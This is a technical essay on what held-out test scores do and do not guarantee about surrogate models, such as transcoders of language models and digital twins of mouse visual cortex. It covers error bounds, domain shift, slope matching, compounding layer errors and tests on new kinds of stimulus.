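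The noise is harder to interpret because it combines the animal's state, activity arriving from elsewhere in the brain, errors of the microscope and of the software that estimates activity from its images, and perhaps real randomness in the cell. It makes up nearly 80% of the variance on a single showing, and ten showings of an image measure only the total noise from all these sources. Some of it is predictable from other inputs. OmniMouse's predictions from video improved when it also received the activity of other neurons, and kept improving as their number grew to 2,048. Part of that gain may be spurious, because a second copy of the target cell could be among those neurons. In a recording with about 7,800 units, any given copy has a 3% chance of being in a random sample of 256 and a 26% chance of being in a sample of 2,048.

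The repeatable part of the response also includes effects other than visual processing. If a bright image reliably makes the pupil shrink, and the neuron's response changes with the pupil, that change recurs on every showing and counts as signal. An image-only twin can learn it and earn a higher CC_norm, but you can't tell from the score whether the neuron was responding to the picture or to the state of the eye.

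## Working out what a held-out error bounds

A held-out score is an average over the inputs in a test set, but people usually want to know how often the surrogate fails, say, or whether an effect found in it also exists in the original. Some of these conclusions can be derived from the score with a few lines of algebra, given certain assumptions. One invented surrogate is enough to prove that others don't follow even from a nearly perfect score. In what follows, $f$ is the original, $s$ is the surrogate and $e(x) = s(x) - f(x)$ is the error on input $x$.

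### How often the surrogate disagrees

Suppose the surrogate and the original rank the same output first on all $n$ test inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$ and the inputs are independent, a test comes out this clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand inputs without a disagreement therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. One disagreement in the thousand raises the limit to 0.47%.

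Dependence between positions in a text raises the limit. If the 1,000 inputs are positions from only 50 documents, and in the extreme case a document's positions either all agree or all disagree, the limit is 5.8%. Choosing a surrogate by its test score also raises the limit. If the tester tried 20 surrogates and kept one that had no disagreements, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

The true error rate can be well above the rate measured in a small test. Mao and colleagues found two disagreements in 150 prompts, or 1.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 4.1%, even if we treat the templated prompts as independent.

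If an error always lies between 0 and $M$, Hoeffding's inequality shows, again at 95% confidence, that the true mean is at most the test mean plus $M\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$. With 1,000 inputs, this margin is $0.039M$. KL divergence has no upper limit, so no finite test can bound its mean without a further assumption. A tester who needs a guarantee can instead use total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and never exceeds 1.

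### The difference between two conditions

Suppose the surrogate's average output is 0.30 higher in condition $A$ than in condition $B$. This difference is off by $\bar e_A - \bar e_B$, and a tester often knows only the mean absolute errors. An average can't be larger in size than the average of the sizes, so

$$|\bar e_A - \bar e_B| \;\le\; \overline{|e|}_A + \overline{|e|}_B.$$

With mean absolute errors of 0.05 and 0.10, the original's difference lies between 0.15 and 0.45. Its sign is therefore certain if the two errors were measured on inputs from the same two conditions and the test set is large enough to ignore sampling error. The difference reaches either extreme only if every error in $A$ has one sign and every error in $B$ has the other.

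The tester needs a separate error for each condition. If 90% of the test inputs belong to $A$ and 10% to $B$, the pooled error in this example is 0.055. The pooled error alone doesn't rule out that all the error is in $B$, where it would average 0.55. The original's difference between $A$ and $B$ could then be anything from −0.25 to 0.85.

For recorded neurons this bound is too loose, because noise in the recording counts as error. The neuron from the noise-ceiling example has a signal power of 0.2 and a noise power of 0.8. If each image is shown ten times and the noise is normally distributed, even a perfect twin has a mean absolute error of about 0.23. This makes the interval ±0.45, which is as large as the standard deviation of the neuron's signal. Signed errors work better because the noise averages out. With 100 test images per condition and a perfect twin, the tester can estimate $\bar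 e_A - \bar e_B$ with a standard error of 0.04 and subtract the estimate from the twin's difference.

### Inputs that become more common

Let $P$ be the population from which the test inputs came and $P'$ the one on which someone will use the surrogate. If no input is more than $w$ times as likely under $P'$ as under $P$, then

$$\sum_x P'(x)\,|e(x)| \;\le\; w \sum_x P(x)\,|e(x)|,$$

so the average error grows at most $w$-fold. An error rate of 2% can become 20% at $w = 10$. At $w = 50$ the limit reaches 100%, so at $w = 100$ the bound is empty. The argument also assumes that the original still gives the same output for the same input. A language model with fixed weights satisfies this, but a mouse may respond differently next week.

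Suppose 1% of the test inputs are Python code and a researcher wants to use the surrogate only on Python, so $w = 100$. The 2% of inputs on which the surrogate fails could include all the Python inputs. But if the test set has 100,000 inputs, about 1,000 are Python, and the tester can score those separately. The $w$-fold bound is mainly useful to readers who have only the overall score.

The held-out error gives no bound for an input that could not occur under $P$, since its $w$ is infinite. It can still bound the average error over a mixture. If 5% of the new inputs are of a kind absent from the test and the other 95% are distributed as before, the error rate is at most $0.95 \times 2\% + 5\% = 6.9\%$, even if the surrogate fails on every input of the absent kind.

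This second bound has a general form in domain adaptation, the branch of learning theory concerned with models that people train on one population and use on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for a classifier $h$, a source population $S$ and a target population $T$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(S,T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\big\}.$$

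Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, and $d_1$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that $S$ and $T$ give to any one set of inputs. The last term covers changes in the correct answers. It is zero for a surrogate of a fixed network, and for a twin it covers any change in how the mouse responds. In the example with 5% new inputs, $d_1$ is 10% and the bound is 12%. When the error lies between 0 and 1, half of $d_1$ is enough, which lowers the bound to 7%, close to the direct calculation.

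The difficulty is that nobody can estimate $d_1$ accurately from samples of arbitrary populations. It also counts differences between the populations that would never cause a surrogate to fail. Ben-David and colleagues therefore compare the populations only through a class $H$ of classifiers. They take the pair in $H$ whose rate of disagreement differs most between $S$ and $T$, and call twice this difference the $H\Delta H$-divergence. With $m$ inputs from each population, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

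$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, \hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

$D$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single member of $H$ achieves on the two populations.

This bound gives no useful number for real surrogates. Networks with millions of weights can have a VC dimension of a million or more, and with $D$ at one million and a billion inputs from each population, the square-root term alone is 0.83. The bound also includes $\lambda$, which nobody can measure without the original's outputs on the new inputs. Those outputs may be unavailable, as with neurons that nobody can record again, and a tester who has them can score the surrogate on them directly.

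As a practical check, Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is right 60% of the time on a balanced mixture, the divergence is 0.4, and half of that would already add 20 percentage points to the error bound. The check only warns of a possible problem, since the classifier may be using a difference that doesn't affect the surrogate.

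*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the theory from classification to other error measures, including those used in regression. Its main bound requires the error measure to be symmetric and to obey the triangle inequality, which means the error between $a$ and $c$ is never more than the error between $a$ and $b$ plus the error between $b$ and $c$. Absolute error meets both conditions. Squared error fails the second, because the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while those between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. KL divergence fails both. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to squared error or KL divergence, the two scores that people most often report for transcoders. The bound also includes the error of the best available surrogate on the new population, and calculating that error again requires the original's outputs there.

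The reliable way to learn how well a surrogate matches the original on new inputs is to test it on those inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) found that simplified copies of small transformers matched the originals less well on unfamiliar inputs.

### Searching for a maximum

Suppose a surrogate equals its original everywhere except in one tiny region, where its output is far too high. A random test input falls in this region with probability one in a million. A test of 100,000 inputs misses the region with probability

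$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

The clean result correctly puts the rate of bad errors below 0.003%, and the true rate is 0.0001%. A random input would almost never land in the false peak, but a thorough search for the input with the highest predicted output is certain to end there, because the surrogate's maximum is there.

The search has moved all the probability onto inputs that had one chance in a million, so $w$ in the previous bound is a million and the bound is empty. Less thorough searches have a smaller $w$. If someone draws $N$ candidates at random from the test population and keeps the one that the surrogate ranks highest, the chance of keeping a given input is at most $N$ times its original probability. After a clean test of 100,000 inputs, the highest-ranked of 1,000 candidates is a bad error with probability at most 3%. Above about 33,000 candidates, the bound is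 empty. A search that adjusts pixels step by step can leave the test population altogether, in which case no $N$ gives a valid bound.

If we assume the error is smooth, it can't have narrow peaks. Suppose the error $e$ can't change by more than $K$ per unit of distance between inputs. Then an input at distance $r$ from a test input $x_i$ has an error of at most $|e(x_i)| + Kr$. If every input has a test input nearby, this bound covers every input, including any input that a search selects.

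When inputs have many dimensions, a test set can't include an input close to every possible input. Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and every possible input must have a test input that differs from it by at most 0.25 in each number. The test set then needs at least $2^d$ inputs, which is about a million for 20 numbers and a number with 694 digits for a greyscale image of 36 by 64 pixels. Natural images fill only a small part of that space, so covering them takes fewer test inputs, but a search over inputs isn't confined to natural images.

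The assumption is also false for many transcoders. A JumpReLU feature contributes nothing just below its threshold and a fixed minimum amount just above it, so the output jumps and no finite $K$ exists. A ReLU transcoder has a finite $K$, and so do many digital twins, at least over a limited range of inputs. But a limit computed from the weights is usually far too large to be useful, and the original also needs a limit, which nobody can compute for a brain. Testers therefore give the original the input that the search found instead.

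### Accurate values with inaccurate slopes

Two functions can agree closely at every input, not just at one, and still have very different slopes. Consider

$$s(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The added term, $\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$, lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so no value is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Its slope is $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)$, so slopes can be off by as much as $1/\varepsilon$, which grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the values are right to within 0.01, but the slopes are wrong by up to 100.

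Anyone who follows the surrogate's gradient to a better stimulus, or uses it to estimate how much one variable influences another, depends on these slopes. Predictions about larger changes are safer. If the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the original both before and after a change, its predicted effect is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, by the same algebra as for two conditions. But when researchers alter an activation inside a network, they often produce a state that no ordinary input produces, and the held-out score doesn't cover the surrogate's error in that state.

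A limit on curvature would close the gap. Assume that $|e(x)| \le \varepsilon$ everywhere and that the slope of $e$ changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x$. Comparing $e$ at $x$ and at $x + h$ gives

$$|e'(x)| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{h} + \frac{Mh}{2},$$

and the best choice of $h$ reduces the right-hand side to $2\sqrt{\varepsilon M}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, slopes are off by at most 0.2. The sine example escapes the limit because its $M$ is a million. ReLU transcoders escape it too, since their slope jumps whenever a feature switches on, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 indicates that real transcoders do have slopes unlike the original's.

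One can instead train the surrogate on slopes. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, add the error in the derivatives to the loss:

$$\sum_i \Big( \lVert s(x_i) - f(x_i) \rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla s(x_i) - \nabla f(x_i) \rVert^2 \Big)$$

For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the derivatives form a Jacobian with four million entries. Instead of computing every entry, one can multiply the Jacobians of the layer and its surrogate by the same random vector and compare the products, using a new vector for each comparison.

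They first tried this on seven functions used to test optimisation methods, with training sets of 20, 100 and 10,000 points. On six of the seven, the error on held-out points fell substantially, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, which is covered in small bumps. Matching its slopes at a few points made the network worse elsewhere, and the method helped only when there was enough data to capture the bumps.

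Czarnecki and colleagues also distilled networks that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders into smaller networks. On held-out episodes, students that had learned slopes matched their teachers more closely than ordinary students did, in both top-ranked action and KL divergence. The gain was largest with little training data and small in Pong, where the player's action makes no difference most of the time. The scores measure agreement on outputs, so they show that slopes help a surrogate predict outputs on new inputs, but not how accurate its slopes are on those inputs.

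Two of their theorems show why that must be a separate test. One states that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can match both the values and the slopes of a smooth function arbitrarily closely throughout a bounded region. The other states that for any finite set of points, some ReLU network has exactly the values and slopes one chooses at those points. In one dimension, their proof puts a short line segment of the right height and slope at each training point and lets the function return to zero in between. This network has zero training loss but is useless almost everywhere away from the training points. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) studies whether training reaches a low loss in wide two-layer networks, but it too concerns a prescribed set of points.

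For transcoders, the same idea is called Jacobian matching. Olah (2025), in an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, suggests that it might help a transcoder use the original's mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes it as forcing the transcoder to learn a more similar procedure. That is too strong, because matching at a finite set of points leaves the transcoder a lot of freedom. Matching Jacobians also can't correct the jumps of a JumpReLU feature, because the derivative on either side of the threshold doesn't include the jump.

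Whether the method works for a full-scale transcoder seems to be an open question. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a different constraint, which pushes each feature during training towards a combination of a few neurons in the original. It made reconstruction only slightly worse.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A low error in every layer doesn't guarantee a low error at the end of the network. Let $F$ be one layer of the original, $G$ the surrogate's version of it, $x_\ell$ the original's state after $\ell$ layers and $\hat x_\ell$ the surrogate's. Then

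$$\hat x_{\ell+1} - x_{\ell+1} = \underbrace{G(\hat x_\ell) - G(x_\ell)}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{G(x_\ell) - F(x_\ell)}_{\text{new error}}.$$

The new error is the ordinary reconstruction error, which the tester measures on the original's own activations. Assume that it is never longer than $\delta$, and that $G$ never moves two states further apart than $L$ times their distance. The length $e_\ell$ of the total error then obeys

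$$e_{\ell+1} \le L\,e_\ell + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n \le \delta\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

if there is no error at the start. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1.1$, the error can reach 2.0 after 17 layers, 40 times the error of a single layer.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every new error points the same way as the inherited one. If the new errors are uncorrelated with the inherited ones, and each layer stretches all errors by exactly $L$, the squared errors add, so the total error is much smaller.

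| $L$ | Worst case after 17 layers | With uncorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 1.1 | 2.03 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 5.30 | 1.67 |

A small change in $L$ thus affects the worst case more than a moderate improvement in $\delta$. At $L = 1.2$, the tester would have to cut the reconstruction error by more than half to match the worst case at $L = 1.1$. Papers that publish reconstruction errors don't report $L$. A JumpReLU transcoder has no finite $L$ because its output jumps at each threshold.

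One can also split the error the other way, into $F(\hat x_\ell) - F(x_\ell)$ and $G(\hat x_\ell) - F(\hat x_\ell)$. $L$ then describes the original, which avoids the problem with JumpReLU, but $\delta$ has to hold on the surrogate's shifted states $\hat x_\ell$, which the usual test doesn't include. A tester can easily collect these states by running the full replacement model, and then compare each transcoder with the original MLP on them. For a CLT the recursion needs extra terms, because an error in one feature enters several later layers directly.

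*DifFRACT* tracked the normalised error of each transcoder during training. Without $L$, those errors don't determine the quality of the finished images, so measuring it required running the whole surrogate. Doing so accounts for compounding errors in any artificial network and takes little compute.

### Adding interventions to the bound

All these bounds concern a surrogate whose internal values nobody has altered. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define a distance between two models that takes alterations into account. They describe a model by its variables, the equations that determine each variable from the others, and a list of allowed interventions, each of which fixes some variables at chosen values. For two models with the same variables, the distance is the largest difference between their resulting states over all inputs $u$ and all allowed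 interventions $i$:

$$d_{\max}(M_1, M_2) = \max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(M_1(u, i),\, M_2(u, i)\big)$$

If the inputs have probabilities, we can average the error over inputs and keep only the worst intervention, or we can calculate how likely the worst intervention is to produce an error of at least $\beta$. The following errors, for four equally likely inputs, show the difference.

| Input | Error with no intervention | Error with one feature switched off |
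|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The worst-case distance is 0.9, the averaged distance is 0.30, and the chance of an error of at least 0.5 is 25%. An ordinary held-out test measures only the 0.05. Accuracy in the middle column, however high, does not limit the errors in the right-hand column.

Altering one variable at a time isn't enough either. Suppose the original produces an output whenever feature $a$ or feature $b$ is active, and both are active on every test input. A surrogate that always produces the output matches the original on every test input, and still matches it when someone switches off only one of the features. The two models differ only when both features are off. For this reason, Beckers and colleagues object to an older distance that counts the pairs of variables for which a single intervention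 has different effects in the two models.

A surrogate's variables often differ from the original's, so the tester needs a map $\tau$ from the original's states to the surrogate's, and a matching map for interventions. The tester intervenes in the original and translates the result, then translates the intervention and runs the surrogate with it. The error is the distance between the two results. The translation can be ambiguous because one intervention in the surrogate can correspond to several in the original. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F, which one could do by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Switching off a surrogate's feature might likewise correspond to many different changes in the original's neurons, with different effects. Beckers and colleagues assign probabilities to the ways of carrying out an intervention, but for a transcoder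 someone would have to justify those probabilities.

The translation $\tau$ can also magnify errors. Beckers and colleagues show that if two detailed models differ by at most $\alpha$, a summary that is exact for one is off by at most $k\alpha$ for the other, where $k$ is the largest factor by which $\tau$ stretches the difference between their states. If the summary is which token ranks first, $k$ can be very large. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference of 0.001 in the scores can change which one ranks first, so $k$ is at least 1,000 if we count a changed token as a distance of 1.

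Nobody can compute the worst case for a large surrogate, since a CLT with 30 million features has $2^{30{,}000{,}000}$ combinations of features to switch off. But the first bound above applies again if a tester draws inputs and interventions at random. If 1,000 independent pairs of an input and an intervention all have errors below $\beta$, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs have errors of $\beta$ or more. This result covers only the kind of intervention that the tester sampled. Testing single-feature changes, for example, would not have exposed the surrogate that ignores $a$ and $b$. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend stating such coverage explicitly. For instance, a tester would report that no deception circuit turned up among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of reporting that none exists.

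## Testing on kinds of input absent from training

Held-out error doesn't bound a surrogate's error on kinds of input missing from the test set, so a tester has to run both the surrogate and the original on those inputs. They are often the inputs people care about most. For example, a neuroscientist with a digital twin trained on natural video may want to show it drifting stripes, because decades of vision research used them. An interpretability researcher with a transcoder trained on web pages may want to explain how a model answers a question about code.

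### Choosing the domains and measuring the drop

A test on new domains has five steps:

1. Before running anything, write down the new domains, the measure, and the largest drop that would still support the planned claim.
2. Score the surrogate on held-out inputs from the familiar domain.
3. Score it on each new domain separately, with the same measure and, for neurons, the same cells.
4. Compute the quantity that the claim is about, such as a neuron's preferred orientation, from both the surrogate and the original.
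5. Report every domain, including those where the surrogate failed.

The first step matters because a tester can easily find a few successes afterwards. If a surrogate has an even chance of doing well on each of ten domains, a tester who looks at all ten will have at least three successes to report 95% of the time. Competitions can prevent this selection. Sensorium 2023, the video successor to the 2022 competition, had a separate track for unfamiliar stimuli. The organisers chose the stimuli, so entrants could not pick domains that suited their models.

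The most informative domains are those where the original might do something it rarely does on familiar inputs. Friedman and colleagues give an example from the retina, where some neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. Early studies used bars and grids, which could not have revealed this response.

A worse score on a new domain doesn't always mean larger errors. Suppose a transcoder has an average squared error of 2 on both web pages and code, but the variance of the MLP's output is 10 on web pages and 5 on code. The FVU is then 0.2 on web pages and 0.4 on code. CC_norm has the same property, although it corrects for noise. Suppose a neuron's signal has a variance of 1 on natural video and 0.25 on flashing dots, and the twin predicts the signal plus an unrelated error with a variance of 0.25 on both. CC_norm is then

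$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 0.25}} \approx 0.89 \quad\text{on video and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.25}} \approx 0.71 \quad\text{on dots.}$$

Reporting the raw error next to the normalised score shows whether the surrogate got worse or the original's responses became less varied. The 0.71 is still a problem for someone who wants to map a neuron's response to dots, because the errors are now as large as the signal.

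The fourth step is necessary because an accurate prediction can still lead to a wrong answer to the question. Suppose a neuron fires at 10, 9.5, 2 and 1 spikes per second for stripes at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and the twin predicts 9.5, 10, 2 and 1. The correlation is 0.996, but the neuron responds most to 0° and the twin to 45°. Fitting a smooth curve through the responses largely solves this particular problem, because both fitted peaks lie about halfway between 0° and 45°.

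### Simplified transformers on brackets and code

Friedman and colleagues ran this kind of test on small transformers, using surrogates that simplify attention. To compute an attention pattern, a transformer turns the vector at each position into a query and a key. The attention from one position to another depends on the dot product of the first position's query and the second position's key. They tried three simplifications:

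- Projection keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the position with the highest weight.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

Their main task was to complete sequences of brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences and scored how well the models predicted closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The models seem to solve the task in two stages. The first attention layer computes how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The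 surrogates simplified only the second attention layer.

The easiest test set reused patterns of opening and closing brackets from training but changed the bracket types. On this set, a surrogate that kept only four of the 32 dimensions of the keys and queries made the same prediction as the original model nearly 100% of the time. On patterns absent from training, the original was still almost always right, but the surrogate often disagreed with it. A researcher who trusted the surrogate would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalises.

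The third test set had deeper nesting than any training sequence, and the original model's accuracy fell to about 75%. A surrogate with eight dimensions did poorly at some depths, such as 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. A surrogate with one-hot attention matched the original well on the other test sets but was slightly more accurate on deep nesting, so it would have led a researcher to overestimate the original's accuracy there.

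The errors suggest why projection and clustering failed. A prominent direction in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even. This helps because a closing bracket's partner is always an odd number of positions back, which rules out half the candidates. On short sequences with unseen patterns, the surrogates tended to attend to a position an even number of steps from the correct one. They kept the information about whether depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer information about depth.

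The test on unseen patterns is weaker evidence about new domains than it first appears. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh sequences from the training distribution. Almost all of these had unseen patterns, because the number of possible patterns grows very fast with length. The results were nearly identical to those for long sequences with unseen patterns, so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed much of the gap. The sequences with familiar patterns were at most 30 tokens long and much shorter than the training sequences, so part of the gap probably comes from length and difficulty. Only the deep-nesting set is clearly outside the training distribution.

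Friedman and colleagues also tested a more natural shift, using computer code. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They simplified one attention head at a time by projection and tested the resulting model on new Java functions, on Java with deeper nesting, and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They measured how often the simplified model predicted the same character as the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly.

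Agreement was higher on Java than on the other three languages, regardless of how many dimensions were kept. Deeper nesting did not lower agreement on Java, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help to predict brackets. Deeper nesting thus caused a gap in one task but not in the other.

The gap also depended on what the model had to predict. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages. That head seems to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. An average over all characters would mostly hide this failure, so a tester should also break down each domain's score by the type of character being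 predicted.

Friedman and colleagues found similarly mixed results on SCAN, a synthetic task in which a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. They found no visible gap when a verb that had appeared in training only as an isolated word was used in new combinations, and a small gap when sequences were longer than those in training. All these models are small, and the code and SCAN experiments changed only one head at a time. Friedman and colleagues point out that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger gaps.

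### What this means for transcoders

These numbers don't apply directly to transcoders, which replace MLPs and leave the attention calculation unchanged. But one explanation that Friedman and colleagues offer could apply to both. A simplification may keep what the original represents most strongly, which is enough on familiar inputs, but lose weaker or rarer features that generalisation depends on.

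The loss that trains a transcoder has a similar bias. Suppose an MLP writes a vector of length 1 whenever a certain concept is present, and the concept occurs on one token in 100,000 of the training text. Ignoring the concept raises the transcoder's average squared error by only 0.00001, so learning a feature for it would barely reduce the loss. If the concept occurs on one token in ten in some other domain, the same omission adds 0.1 to the average squared error there, 10,000 times as much. But large transcoders are trained on billions of tokens of varied text, so a new domain rarely differs from their training data as much as Go did for a model trained only on Java.

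The best-known agreement figures don't establish whether surrogates match the original models on kinds of input absent from training. Ameisen and colleagues tested on text like the pretraining data, and Mao and colleagues' surrogate probably included error terms.

Testing a transcoder on a new domain takes little effort, since anyone with the weights can run the original model on the same text. The tester scores the transcoder separately on English web pages, code, conversations and other languages, and reports the error and L0 (the average number of active features per token) for each. A JumpReLU transcoder can activate more features on unfamiliar text. If the error (FVU) stays at 0.2 but L0 rises from 80 to 200, the transcoder is as accurate as before, but its explanations are harder to read. A TopK transcoder can't activate more features, so its error would rise instead.

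When researchers apply a base model's transcoder to a chat model, two things change at once. Running both models on both kinds of text separates them, as in this invented example:

| FVU | Web pages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Chat model | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The new kind of text alone raises the error by 0.06 and the new weights alone raise it by 0.04, but together they raise it by 0.15, so testing each change separately would have missed a third of the increase. If the transcoder does poorly, the obvious remedy is to add conversations to its training data. The tester then needs another kind of text that is absent from that data to find out whether the transcoder generalises.

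For a transcoder, the derived quantity in step 4 might be the meaning of a feature. If researchers labelled a feature using the web pages that activate it most, they should check that the label also fits the texts that activate it in the new domain.

### A mouse twin on five new kinds of stimulus

Wang and colleagues trained their mouse twin on natural video only and tested it on natural video and five other kinds of stimulus:

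| Stimulus | What the mouse saw |
|---|---|
| Natural images | Still pictures |
| Drifting Gabor filters | Soft-edged patches of moving stripes, each shown for one second with a random position, direction, spacing and speed |
| Flashing Gaussian dots | One blurred black or white dot at a time, shown for 0.3 seconds at one of 493 positions |
| Directional pink noise | A random texture moving in one of 16 directions |
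| Random dot kinematograms | Many dots, half or all of which moved together in a line, towards or away from the centre, or in a circle |

No part of the twin, including the core trained on eight mice, was trained on any of these five. For each of four new mice, Wang and colleagues fitted two twins at each of seven amounts of natural video, one with the shared core and one with a new core trained on that mouse alone, making 56 twins in all.

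The shared core helped on every kind of stimulus. On natural video, twins with the shared core exceeded a median CC_norm of 0.65 in all four mice with less than 30 minutes of training video, while the individual twins needed more than 60 minutes. On drifting Gabors, twins with the shared core exceeded 0.55 with 16 minutes of video, while the individual twins needed more than an hour to do as well. Wang and colleagues give the scores for the other four kinds of stimulus only in graphs.

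Both 0.65 and 0.55 are thresholds, and the twins reached them with different amounts of training, so the difference between them doesn't measure the drop in accuracy from natural video to Gabors. The 16-minute twins captured at least 30% (0.55 squared) of the explainable variance in the median neuron's response to Gabors. That is impressive for a stimulus absent from training, but the twins could still have missed up to 70% of that variance.

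Wang and colleagues' comparison of their recurrent core with a version that also used attention supports the same conclusion as the shared core. On natural video and on all five new stimuli, the two versions did about equally well when trained on the full data, and the version without attention did better when trained on only four minutes of video. Scores on familiar video therefore predicted how the two twins would compare on unfamiliar stimuli, at least in these two comparisons, but not how accurate either twin would be.

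The new stimuli also share features with natural video, which contains edges at every angle and motion in every direction. A patch of drifting stripes combines the two in a simple form. Throughout, the mice watched a monitor with their heads fixed and had no task, so we can't infer from the result how well the twin would do if a mouse were performing a task or moving freely. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the model to freely moving animals.

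### Checking preferences as well as responses

Wang and colleagues then measured the preferences of about 30,000 neurons in three mice, both in the mice and in their twins. The orientation comparison described earlier, with a median difference of 4° for the most sharply tuned neurons, comes from this experiment. Random guesses would give a median difference of 45°, because two orientations can differ by at most 90°. Part of the 4° must come from noise in the recordings, which makes the orientation measured in the mouse uncertain.

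Preferred direction also matched closely for strongly tuned neurons. To estimate preferred location, Wang and colleagues averaged the positions of the flashing dots, weighting each by the neuron's response. Among neurons with a strong spatial preference in the twin, the median distance between the estimates from the twin and the recorded neuron was 2% of the monitor's width. They equated this to about 2° of the visual field, but it is about 4° near the centre of the screen, where one centimetre covers 3.8°. Both figures are smaller than the dots, whose brightness had a standard deviation of about 8°. The close match applies only to a minority of neurons, because most showed no strong spatial preference with this stimulus.

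The preferences are more accurate than a CC_norm of 0.55 might suggest, probably for two reasons. Each tuning curve averages many presentations of every direction, so errors unrelated to direction tend to cancel. The threshold also excludes broadly tuned neurons. The twin is therefore better evidence for a sharply tuned neuron's preferred orientation than for its response to a particular Gabor at a particular moment.

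*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) used twins of the same design to study whether connected neurons in the MICrONS mouse also respond alike. Its main measure was the signal correlation, the correlation between two neurons' average responses across many stimuli. The MICrONS recordings contain only six natural clips with ten showings each, so signal correlations computed directly from the recordings are unreliable. Ding and colleagues instead computed them from the twin's responses to 250 new clips.

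Ding and colleagues validated this method in three other mice. Each mouse watched 36 clips ten times. Thirty of the clips served as a benchmark, and the other six imitated the MICrONS recordings. The twins' correlations were closer to the benchmark than those from the six recorded clips. A surrogate with imperfect predictions can therefore give better estimates than a short recording, because it can be run on far more stimuli and its responses have no noise. But all the clips were natural films, so this is a test on a familiar domain. It is also indirect evidence about the MICrONS mouse, because it shows that the method produces good twins of other mice.

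Ding and colleagues also compared orientation tuning curves from twins and mice, and found a very close match among the neurons that passed a threshold, which more than half did. For this comparison they used a different version of the twin, and trained its mouse-specific parts on oriented noise as well as natural films to get the best possible match in orientation tuning. The test stimulus was also oriented noise, so the match is probably weak evidence of how well the twin predicts responses to unfamiliar stimuli. Wang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their twins had learned only from natural video. Ding and colleagues write that validation experiments remain essential when someone uses the twin with new kinds of stimulus.

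### Replaying classic brain-imaging experiments

Another approach is to repeat famous experiments on the surrogate and check whether it reproduces the known results. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, did this with TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) signals across the human brain. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. TRIBE v2 passes video, sound and text through three existing AI models, and a transformer then predicts the fMRI signal from their internal activations.

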